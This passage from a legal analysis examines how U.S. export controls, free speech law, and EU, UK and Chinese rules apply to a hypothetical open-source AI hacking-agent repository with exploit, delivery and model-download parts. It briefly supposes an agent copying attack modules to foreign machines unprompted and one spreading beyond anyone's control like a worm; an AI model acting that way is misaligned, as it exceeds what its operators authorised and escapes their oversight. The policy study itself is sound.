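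The discussion of links in *Corley* is relevant to part 6, the script that downloads open weights from another host. The trial judge had barred links only where the person responsible knew that the other site carried DeCSS, knew that offering DeCSS was unlawful, and linked to the site in order to spread the program. Newman upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution required all those conditions. A script that fetches a file automatically is more functional than a link. If the government ever restricted certain weights, a maintainer who knowingly kept such a script could not rely on the fact that another site hosted the files.

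### The State Department and the Liberator

In 2013, export officials first confronted files that people could use to make physical objects. Cody Wilson, then a law student in Texas, had founded Defense Distributed to publish designs for guns that people could print at home. That May, the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times within days.

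The State Department's export office then wrote to Wilson that the files might be technical data under the ITAR and that posting them might be an unlicensed export. It told him to take them down until it decided whether the Munitions List covered them. He complied and filed the requests for a ruling. The department took about two years to answer, and by then he had sued.

Defense Distributed asked for an order letting it publish its files while the case continued. Judge Robert Pitman refused in 2015, treating the ITAR rules as content-neutral. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, affirmed 2–1 without deciding whether the company was likely to win its free speech claim. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would delay the company, while wrongly allowing publication would leave them online permanently, whatever a later judgment held.

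Judge Edith Jones dissented. She considered the restriction a content-based prior restraint on Americans discussing lawful activity, and she doubted that Congress had meant "export" to include posting technical information on a website in the United States.

The majority's reasoning would help the government in the early stages of almost any case about open agent code, because a published repository is as hard to withdraw as the files in that case. It would help much less at a final hearing, where the court has to decide the constitutional question. The reasoning also depends on the files being offline when the case begins. The test repository has been public from the start, and ordering the maintainer to remove it would leave other people's copies in place.

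### The settlement and the states

The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and in January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Although the government was winning, it settled that June. The State Department agreed to temporarily exempt the files from the Munitions List, send the company a letter approving their release, pursue a permanent rule change, and pay nearly $40,000 of the company's costs. Defense Distributed put the files back online in late July.

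Eight states and the District of Columbia sued within days, and more states joined later. On 31 July 2018 Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the settlement's exemption, which had reversed the department's policy after a change of administration. In November 2019 he set the exemption aside on two grounds, neither of which concerned the First Amendment. The department had not given Congress the notice that the law requires before removing an item from the Munitions List, and it had not explained why files it had long called dangerous were now harmless.

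In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments published rules moving most non-automatic firearms, and the related files, from the ITAR to the EAR. Under the ordinary EAR definition, the posted gun files would have counted as published and escaped export control, so BIS added § 734.7(c) to keep them controlled. The states went back to court, and another Seattle judge blocked the transfer for gun files in March 2020. A divided Ninth Circuit panel lifted that order in April 2021, and BIS has controlled the files since. The panel found that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions, much as Judge Richey had found in *Karn*.

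### What § 734.7(c) covers

The clause, as the eCFR gives it, keeps posted software or technology subject to the EAR if four conditions hold:

- it is for producing a firearm, frame or receiver in one of four listed ECCNs;
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet;
- it is in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code";
- it is "ready for insertion" into a machine that uses it to make a frame, a receiver or a complete firearm.

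A receiver is the part of a gun that houses the firing mechanism. G-code is a list of movements for a machine tool. AMF describes an object's shape, which the printer's software has to slice into layers before printing. By naming AMF, BIS accepted that a file can be "ready" even if a program still has to convert it. The user also has to supply a printer and plastic and do some assembly.

Anyone may still post an essay on how the Liberator works, a drawing that a machine cannot use, or a file for a magazine, because the clause does not cover them. BIS can therefore reasonably claim that it regulates manufacture, not ideas, although converting a design file into a printable one may take only minutes. No appeals court has ruled on whether the clause complies with the First Amendment.

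The clause only removes the exclusion, so the ordinary rules apply to a file that foreigners can download. Unlike the encryption rule, it does not define posting as an export. Defense Distributed now screens its visitors, sends files by encrypted transfer and refuses people outside the United States. A website that complied with an export rule would operate in roughly this way. The company still has users, but it no longer publishes in the sense that open-source developers use the word.

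### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

New Jersey went further than BIS. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or any other gun component. The ban covered distribution to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law.

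In *Defense Distributed v. Platkin* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not explained whether their files were expressive or functional. The judge invited them to add the missing facts, but they appealed instead. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a unanimous Third Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal on 12 February 2026 in an opinion by Judge Krause.

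Krause asked first whether the First Amendment covers something at all, and then whether it protects it against a particular law. The courts in *Corley* and *Junger* had counted function against a programmer only at the second stage, when weighing the government's reasons. Krause also considered function at the first stage. Purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" gets no First Amendment review. Anyone seeking that review has to show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

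She rejected the comparison in *Junger* between source code and a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

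Her test has five considerations: the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. She did not apply them to the gun files. The complaint mixed printable files with text files about firearms statutes and did not make clear which ones the law covered or what ideas they conveyed.

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the legal arm of a gun-control group, presents it as a clear win for regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. Everytown's headline goes too far, since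 a plaintiff with a better complaint could still win. But the burden of proof matters to a volunteer. Under *Junger*, the maintainer of the test repository starts with a protected activity and the government has to justify regulating it, whereas under Krause's test the maintainer has to meet a burden of proof before the government has to respond.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the decision split from the Sixth Circuit and from a consensus that also includes the Second and D.C. Circuits. They describe the gun files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves and need software, materials and human judgment to make anything. They also report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted Krause's test two weeks after her ruling. According to the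 docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), New Jersey first declined to respond, the Court asked it to do so in September, and it filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not decided by early December whether to take the case. The petition also raises a venue dispute, which the Court could address instead of the question about code.

The "do not self-execute" argument is stronger for gun files than for agent code. A printable pistol file does nothing until someone feeds it to a printer and assembles the parts, whereas an agent framework, once started, chooses its own next step. If the Supreme Court sided with Defense Distributed because its files are inert, the ruling would do little to help the framework's maintainer.

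### Drafting a "ready to run" clause

BIS could copy the structure of the gun clause. A draft might read:

Software described in ECCN 4D004 remains subject to the EAR after someone posts it on a public website, if it is ready to run. It is ready to run if a user can generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software with it by supplying only a target, an ordinary computer and access to an AI model, without writing more code.

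The reference to a model is necessary because the framework does almost nothing without one. Like the printer in the gun clause, the model counts as equipment that the user brings. The comparison is imperfect because a printer adds nothing to a pistol's design, while a model may supply most of the skill in an attack.

On their own, the control loop (Part 1) and the scanner wrappers (Part 3) would fall outside the export controls on intrusion software. Both are ready to run, but neither produces such software.

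Part 2, the English instructions, is harder. A user can paste them into a capable coding assistant, which may then write the missing tools without the user writing any code. If prose counts as software, which is doubtful, the draft could cover a text that a magazine might print. A careful drafter would expressly exclude natural language, but that would leave a large gap, because the maintainer could delete the exploit module and publish a detailed description of it for an assistant to rebuild. Gun drawings and conversion software create the same problem, but a coding assistant can start from much less.

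Export controls matter most for Part 4, the exploit module. 4D004 would cover it if it counts as "specially designed", which depends on how much it adds to what the model can already do.

The clause as drafted would not cover Part 5, the delivery and control module. Because the module contains encryption, it is classified under 5D002 instead of 4D004, and public encryption source code is outside the EAR under § 742.15(b). BIS would have to name 5D002 in the clause and override § 742.15(b) for hacking tools. Otherwise anyone could avoid the clause by adding a standard encryption library.

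**Part 6**, the download script, produces nothing itself but makes the other parts more convenient to use. Removing it would not free the other parts from control, because the draft assumes that users can get a model.

If the six parts were posted together, they would be covered once BIS fixed the encryption problem. The maintainer could then split them among several repositories, and BIS would have to decide whether a project that needs more than one download is still "ready". The gun clause seldom raises this question because a single file is enough to make a receiver.

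Vagueness would probably not defeat the draft. New Jersey's opponents had argued that "may be used" left programmers unsure what was covered, since a file that is useful to one person may be useless to another. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that close cases are a matter of proof. A file's ability to make a receiver is fairly stable, but whether a framework can produce a working exploit without more code depends on the model the user connects. A repository outside the clause in January could therefore fall inside it in June even if no one changed its code. An author would need a fixed reference, such as performance with a named model on the day of posting.

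A First Amendment challenge would be more serious. With gun files, BIS can control the machine file and leave the drawing free. Python agent code is both the tool and its explanation, so a clause that controls the tool also controls the explanation. Under *Corley*, the maintainer could argue that the clause burdens much more speech than necessary. BIS could limit it to packaged versions, such as a one-command installer. That would be easier to defend but would achieve very little, because people could still get the source and install it by hand without much difficulty.

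*TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, would help the government. The Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the app raised First Amendment concerns, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, giving weight to the government's judgment on national security. It also held that the government need not address every part of a problem at once, which BIS could cite against the objection that foreign developers would keep posting similar tools. However, the case concerned one company under a foreign adversary's influence, and a court would have to go considerably further to uphold a rule covering every author of a certain kind of program.

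A licence to post code publicly would also differ from most licences, which name a recipient and a use. It would have to permit delivery to anyone, including the governments and criminals the entry exists to stop. BIS would have few grounds to grant one, and a court would notice that a licensing scheme refusing nearly everyone works as a ban.

### Code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, came closer to running on its own than a printed gun, which needs an owner, or DeCSS, which needed someone with a disc. It consisted of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions when users call them. A user deposited coins in a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, with a cryptographic proof that hid the connection between the deposit and the withdrawal.

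In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing included the addresses of its smart contracts, so Americans could no longer legally use them. Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Pitman, who had also handled the Liberator case, ruled for the Treasury in August 2023 without a trial.

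The Fifth Circuit reversed on 26 November 2024, interpreting sanctions statutes that let the President block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. According to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, the court held that immutable smart contracts are not property under those statutes. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove the contracts. Nobody could own them in any useful sense, because nobody could stop others from using them. The court thought any update to the law was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

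*Van Loon* is the leading American decision on published code that runs without an operator. The Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not sanction Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts because they were not property, but people sometimes cite the case for more than that. It did not decide a free speech question, and it does not directly limit the EAR, because BIS's authority covers "software" whether or not it is anyone's property. The decision matters more where the government relies on the sanctions statutes, though it leaves the government plenty of room there too. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning would not seem to apply where an organisation keeps some control over its network. The maintainer of the test repository can edit or delete the GitHub page, and each user can switch off their own copy. Only an agent that had spread beyond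 anyone's ability to stop it would resemble the immutable contracts, and a court would have much less sympathy for it because it would be a computer worm.

Prosecutors meanwhile charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm's lawyers argued that he had written and published software and was not responsible for what strangers did with it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges in September 2024, relying on the distinction in *Corley* between what code expresses and what it does. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors could retry those two charges, and Storm asked Failla to throw out the conviction.

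The government built much of its case on what Storm did besides publishing. He and his partners ran a website that made the contracts easy to use, profited from the service, and according to prosecutors knew that North Korean hackers were using it. A maintainer who only posts agent code for free is in a much better position than Storm, but would lose that advantage by hosting the framework as a paid service and continuing to serve a customer after learning that the customer is attacking hospitals.

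### Are model weights speech?

Part 6 fetches the model weights, which give the framework most of its ability and have the least settled legal status of its components. Weights are billions of numbers set by a training process rather than written line by line by a programmer, so they are not source code in the ordinary sense. Even the developer cannot read most of them as statements about anything.

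Rozenshtein (2024) relies on this difference in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that programmers exchange ideas through source code, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. The argument fits *Corley* and fits Krause's test even better. Its weak point is the word "mainly", because researchers also study weights to learn how models represent concepts, and publish altered versions to demonstrate findings. A researcher who could show such use would have a claim like Bernstein's, though it would not obviously extend to a company releasing a product.

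An article in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. It divides an AI system into inputs, outputs, inference algorithms and weights, and urges lawmakers to be precise about which they are regulating. One argument for this view does not depend on anyone being able to read the weights. People use models to write and to learn, and the Supreme Court has protected the means of speech as well as speech itself. In 1983 it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A rule against releasing any strong open model would resemble that tax, while a rule limited to models that can break into defended networks would be more like a rule on burglary tools, even though the same models can also write poetry.

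Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any regime licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution. If courts later decide that weights are speech, the regime is more likely to survive, and if they decide otherwise, developers still get clear criteria and prompt decisions. A government that omitted these protections would risk losing the whole regime over a question that no appeal court has decided.

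The usual safeguards come from film-censorship cases, where a censor who misses the deadline loses and the film is shown. If the same rule applied to model weights, a dangerous model could be released because an office was short of staff, and nobody could take it back. The Fifth Circuit kept the Liberator files offline in 2016 because publishing them would have been similarly irreversible. A workable scheme would probably let the government ask a judge for more time in a specific case, with evidence, which is closer to how courts handle other threatened disclosures. This would be slower than officials want and riskier than developers of open models would like.

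### Instructions, source code and weights compared

The entries below compare the three kinds of material in the test repository using Krause's considerations. They show what a court would probably find, though evidence about a particular project could change those findings.

| | English instructions (part 2) | Source code (parts 1, 3, 4 and 5) | Weights (fetched by part 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Ordinary prose | Readable text that a computer can often run directly | Billions of numbers |
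| Typical use | People paste it into a model, and some read and adapt it | People run it, read it and change it | People load it and run it, and a few study it |
| Who communicates with whom | Author to model, and author to other users | Programmer to computer, and programmer to programmer | Mostly developer to computer |
| Purpose | To direct an agent, and to explain a method | To attack or test systems, and to show how | To generate output of any kind |
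| What it communicates | A method, in words | A method, exactly | Very little until someone runs it |

On this comparison, the instructions have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection and the model weights the weakest. The order is roughly reversed for danger, because the instructions are useless without a capable model, and a capable model may need very few of them. The weights are therefore both the easiest part for a government to regulate under the First Amendment and the part that contributes most to an attack. But they usually belong to someone other than the maintainer, often in another country, and they are useful for almost any other purpose.

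The strong claim for English instructions has a limit, because *Corley* held that a programmer's communication to a computer is never protected, and a prompt is such a communication. Krause's focus on the use that a regulation burdens still protects the maintainer. A rule against posting part 2 burdens its use as a text that people read, discuss and improve. The speech argument matters less as a rule comes closer to the launch of an agent. A rule against using part 2 to launch an agent at somebody else's network burdens only the text's use as a command, and hacking laws already forbid that without raising a First Amendment problem.

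Other writing addressed to models raises the same issue. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values would raise First Amendment problems. Those documents are also instructions that a machine absorbs, but they express opinions about how a model should behave, and a government that edited them would be choosing among those opinions. Part 2 of the test repository contains fewer opinions and more procedure. An instruction for the model to ask before attacking anything outside the agreed scope falls somewhere between opinion and procedure.

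Prose can also lose its protection because of what the author intends. In 1997 a federal appeal court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Liability on this basis does not depend on a legal theory about code or on a licensing office, but it does require proof of intent, which would seldom be available against the test repository's maintainer, who does not know who downloads it.

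## Whose law applies to code written and copied everywhere

The First Amendment limits only American officials. A developer in Lyon or Shenzhen deals first with the French or Chinese government. A single public project can have contributors, servers and users in dozens of countries, so several states may have some claim to jurisdiction over it.

### Four links between a state and a program

States base their claims over software on four kinds of link:

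- **Origin:** someone made the software in that state.
- **Location:** a copy is on that state's territory, or is leaving it.
- **Person:** a citizen, resident or company of that state writes, sends or services it.
- **Content:** a foreign product contains that state's software, or someone made the product with that state's tools.

Most states rely mainly on location and control what crosses their borders. The United States uses all four. BIS treats American software as subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so a private American program is still covered after a buyer in Brazil resells it to a buyer in Chile. A private French program is also covered if its owner stores a copy on a server in Virginia.

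These claims are meant to overlap. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, complying with a foreign export law does not excuse anyone from complying with the EAR, or vice versa.

### American code inside a foreign product

A foreign product that contains American software is not automatically subject to the EAR. Under the de minimis rule, the product is outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or no more than 10% if it is going to an embargoed country in Groups E:1 or E:2. Content counts as controlled if it would itself need a licence for the same destination.

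Suppose a Brazilian company buys the private exploit module from the American company in the earlier example, builds it into a $10,000 product, and wants to sell the product to a software company in Shanghai. If the module accounts for $800 of the price, BIS has no jurisdiction over the sale. If it accounts for $2,000, the sale is still outside the EAR, but a sale to Iran would fall under the EAR. At $3,000 the Brazilian company needs an American licence for Shanghai, even if no American takes part in the deal. The company has to do the calculation itself and keep a record of its method. The de minimis rule does not exempt the module if the company resells it separately.

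If the module encrypts its traffic, the company can use the percentages only once the American encryption has met certain conditions, such as a BIS classification under Licence Exception ENC.

A test based on percentages of value works better for machine tools than for code. The Brazilian company could lower the American share by charging more for the same product. If it gave the product away, there would be no price from which to calculate that share, although BIS accepts values that a company derives from its production costs.

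None of this matters if the company builds its product from the public test repository. Published software is not subject to the EAR, so it does not count towards the product's controlled American content. BIS expressly confirms this for public encryption source code that meets the conditions of § 742.15(b). The company could take all six parts from GitHub and sell the result as a closed product without having to apply to BIS for a licence because of the American code.

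### Foreign products made with American tools

The foreign-direct-product rules cover some products that have no American content. BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if it is the immediate, or "direct", product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant that is itself such a product. BIS developed these rules mainly to stop foreign chip factories from using American equipment and designs to supply restricted customers.

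Part 734 contained eleven foreign direct product rules in April 2026, including one on foreign-made model weights that BIS had announced in May 2025 it would rescind. Each rule combines a type of product with a destination or a customer. One rule for Russia and Belarus, for example, covers foreign items on the control list that are direct products of any listed American software or technology. A stricter rule covers Russian and Belarusian military customers that carry a particular footnote on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations, and applies even if the foreign item is not on the control list.

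This could matter for agent frameworks because they mainly produce code. Suppose the Brazilian company runs the private American exploit module in São Paulo, and the module writes an exploit for a Brazilian-made router. If the module is 4D004 software and the exploit is its direct product, selling the exploit to one of the listed Russian military customers would need an American licence, even though the exploit contains no American code and exploits are not on the control list.

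The company could reply that the AI model, which the company downloaded from a Chinese developer, produced the exploit, and that the module only prompted the model. BIS would point out that the module tests and corrects each draft. The "specially designed" test raises a similar question about how much the module contributes, and the answer would again depend on evidence about the module's design.

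The military-customer rule applies only if the American software is subject to the EAR, so the public version of the module would not bring the exploit within BIS's jurisdiction. Publishing the test repository therefore takes both the repository and most of what foreign users make with it outside the EAR. What a foreign user makes might still be subject to the EAR for another reason, such as American components.

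### Foreign colleagues and private source code

Deemed exports connect jurisdiction to a person's nationality, and BIS also applies the idea abroad. If an American company lawfully sent the source code of its exploit module to a security firm in Lyon, and the firm showed it to a Chinese engineer there, the disclosure would be a deemed reexport to China. The firm would have to follow American law because the code came from the United States, even though the firm and the engineer are both in France.

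BIS relaxes this rule for employers abroad. The Lyon firm needs no separate permission if the EAR would allow an export to the engineer's own country without a licence or under a licence exception. Other exemptions cover regular employees from trusted countries, and employees the firm has screened for contacts with countries under an American arms embargo. Licence Exception ACE would often permit the disclosure too, but a firm must know about the American rule to check whether the exception applies.

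Storing code on a foreign server can also be an export. BIS makes an exception for unclassified software if it is encrypted end to end to certain technical standards, only the sender and the intended recipient have the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not intentionally store it in a country under an American arms embargo. An ordinary private repository probably doesn't qualify, because the hosting company displays the files in a browser and can usually read them.

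### What Americans may not do, even with public code

Jurisdiction based on the person matters most for public software, because it can apply even when the software is not subject to the EAR. Under § 744.6, a "U.S. person" needs a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence users. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

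The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which gives the text in force in August 2026, sets out four kinds of support:

- sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that a prohibited user will use it;
- transferring such an item within a foreign country with the same knowledge;
- facilitating either of these;
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a prohibited user.

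The military-intelligence rule covers users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the embargoed countries. BIS reviews applications to support these users with a presumption of denial. BIS excludes published software from a separate set of chip-making prohibitions in § 744.6, but says this exclusion does not limit the military-intelligence rule.

Posting the test repository for everyone is probably not "support", because the maintainer performs no service for any particular user. BIS also took the view in 2011 that posting encryption software for anonymous download did not give the poster knowledge of a prohibited export. But the words "may assist" are broad, and some maintainers learn who their users are. For example, an account that the maintainer knows belongs to a Russian military-intelligence unit might ask on the project's public page for help running the exploit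 module. Writing the fix would be hard to distinguish from servicing the unit's software, even though the module and the fix are both public. The maintainer might have a First Amendment defence for a public explanation, but a weaker one for private technical support.

The current rule covers military-intelligence users, which BIS defines as intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services or national guard, so a civilian spy agency can fall outside it. Congress has given BIS authority over Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using that authority to cover military users and intelligence users more generally. The August 2026 text of § 744.6 does not include the change. Adopting it would do more to regulate the maintainer's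 conduct than a new list entry, because a list entry does not apply to published code.

### Sanctions and informational materials

The Treasury's sanctions also apply to Americans wherever they are, barring them from dealing with sanctioned parties or providing most services to countries under full embargo. Some programmes extend to foreign companies that Americans own or control. BIS warns that such a company may be barred from exporting a product even when its American content is below the de minimis level.

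Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the President may not use to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. This exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, covers materials such as publications, films, compact disks and artworks, regardless of format or means of transmission. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as parallel to the EAR's exclusion for published software and traces both to First Amendment values.

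BIS wrote the EAR's exclusion and can amend it, but the Treasury cannot repeal the sanctions exemption because Congress wrote it into a statute. If a President declared an emergency over hacking agents and banned Americans from publishing them, the government would have to explain why the exemption did not apply.

The government could argue, among other things, that a program falls outside the statute's exemption for informational materials. The statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or hear, and a user can run an agent framework without reading it. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, but they were concerned with the videos and messages that users exchange. Source code fits the exemption better than a compiled program does, for much the same reasons that it has a stronger free speech claim.

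The Treasury's regulations exempt informational materials from sanctions only if they were "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. An American who writes a new exploit module to order for an Iranian agency therefore gets no protection, though one who posts a finished module might. The Treasury's Iran rules also exclude software that is subject to the EAR from the exemption, so whether the exemption covers the test repository depends partly on whether the EAR does. Code that counts as published avoids that exclusion, but a private fork does not.

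The statute's sanctions exemption excludes materials that export law controls for certain security purposes, which gives BIS some indirect influence over its scope. A rule that kept posted agent frameworks subject to the EAR might also remove them from the exemption, and would at least give the Treasury an argument that they no longer qualified. Even where the exemption applies, it covers the materials but not every related service. A maintainer who ran the framework for a sanctioned bank would be selling a service rather than publishing materials.

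### Running a tool and sending a copy

An American can use a hacking tool against a foreign network without exporting the tool. BIS considers three ways a penetration tester might work for a client abroad.

If the tester runs the software on a server in the United States and connects to the client's network, no export takes place. If the tester runs programs or scripts on the client's own machines, BIS says this is not necessarily an export either, but downloading controlled software onto the client's network before using it could need a licence. If the tester travels abroad with the software on a laptop, that is an export, but a licence exception for tools of the trade covers temporary trips to most countries.

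BIS says in the same guidance that the EAR do not control services, so "hacking" in the ordinary sense is outside the EAR unless someone also exports controlled hardware, software or technical data. This is accurate for an ordinary client but too broad as a description of the regulations, because § 744.6 restricts services for military-intelligence users. Computer-crime law governs the rest, where the outcome depends on whether the target's owner agreed.

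An agent framework makes the distinction harder to maintain. A human tester decides whether to copy a tool onto a client's server in Shanghai, but an agent may copy it on its own during a job, because a tool often works better from inside the network. If the American company ran its private framework from Ohio and the agent copied the delivery module to a machine in Shanghai, the company would have exported the module without anyone deciding to. The exploits and the programs that the agent plants on a target are not on the control list, so the problem arises only for the modules that generate, deliver or command them. The company could prevent it by setting the framework to keep those modules on its own server.

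Neither running nor copying published code needs permission under the list, so the distinction does not affect licensing for the public repository. Foreign customers' remote access to a hosted model is the subject of a separate dispute, which arose when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. Its Annex I reproduces the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, including 4D004. The EU's definition of "export" is wider than the ordinary American one in that it includes making software available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A developer in Lyon who posts controlled code on a public website is therefore exporting it.

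The developer needs no licence, however, because Annex I includes the Wassenaar list's General Software Note, which releases public code.

The Note is narrower than the American exclusion because it only takes software off the list, and the regulation has several controls on unlisted items. Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which EU law defines as dual-use items specially designed to covertly surveil people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs an authorisation if the national authority has informed it that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation.

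Article 5 could perhaps apply to a public repository, since its wording does not exempt public software and posting counts as an export. But it was written for a company selling a surveillance system to a police force. To apply it here, an authority would have to tell the Lyon developer that the code was or might be intended for repression, and the developer could respond only by taking the page down. The test repository would also probably fall outside the definition, because its author designed it to break into systems rather than to watch people. A fork rebuilt to track journalists through their phones would come much closer to meeting it.

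Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. A government could therefore add agent frameworks to its national list without waiting for Wassenaar, and would have to decide whether to apply the public-domain exclusion to them.

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the EU's previous regulation, No 428/2009, and amended it as domestic law for Great Britain. Northern Ireland still applies the EU's rules. The older regulation also treats making software available electronically to people abroad as an export, and the British control list includes the intrusion-software entries and the General Software Note. The main difference for agent code is that the older regulation has no counterpart to Article 5 of the current EU regulation. Britain can control unlisted items for other reasons, chiefly when the exporter knows or has been told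 that they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

Neither regime generally controls a copy after export. If a German company lawfully exports its private framework to Brazil, EU law does not usually require another licence for the Brazilian buyer to resell it, though the original licence may set conditions on resale. American law would require a licence for the resale if the framework were American.

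### China's draft controls

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. According to the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while other regulations set conditions for exporting restricted ones. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that exporting a restricted technology requires approval from the commerce ministry, and that companies can freely export everything else but must register the contract afterwards.

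On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

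Two of the proposed entries describe the test repository better than anything in the Wassenaar list. One would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The other would restrict AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Both appear in the account by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, which also sets out the thresholds for agents. An agent's technology would be restricted if it met any one of these:

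- **planning:** it breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the steps;
- **coordination:** it runs at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reaches 85% agreement;
- **tool use:** it works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more.

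The Wassenaar states judge a tool by what its developer designed it to do, whereas under the Chinese draft an agent is judged by how well it performs. Performance is easier to test, but the result would depend on which model the user connects, as it would with a "ready to run" clause.

The draft is lenient toward ordinary commerce. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology.

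That promise is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for public technology. If open-source code is outside the controls, its author should need no licence, not even a simplified one. Both could hold if the exclusion covers only code that is already public, and the first release of restricted code from China is itself an export that needs the simplified licence. BIS settled the equivalent American question in the publisher's favour in 2016, but the Chinese announcement contains no such statement. The question is more serious for an AI-driven generator of malicious code, because that entry would be in the prohibited part of the catalogue, where no licence is available.

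Under the interim rules, from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before transferring ownership abroad, licensing domestic technology for use abroad, or letting a foreign party become the owner or controller. An open-source licence does license technology for use abroad, but registering involves stating the recipient, the country and the expected price, and a volunteer who posts code for anyone to use has no recipient to name. Companies with ordinary deals can supply these details. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, had completed registration within a week, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026).

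Under the wording of the regulation behind the catalogue, such a volunteer is arguably not exporting at all. Clifford Chance summarises the regulation as defining technology export as a transfer out of mainland China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload is not obviously any of these. But the firm also considers the regulation broad enough to cover almost every transfer abroad in any form.

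China can still assert jurisdiction over a company after it and its staff have moved abroad. The company behind Manus, an AI agent that Chinese developers launched in early 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and the company abandoned the deal in August, as 荣 recounts. The authorities used their power to review foreign investment rather than the catalogue, but the case involved the kind of software at issue here.

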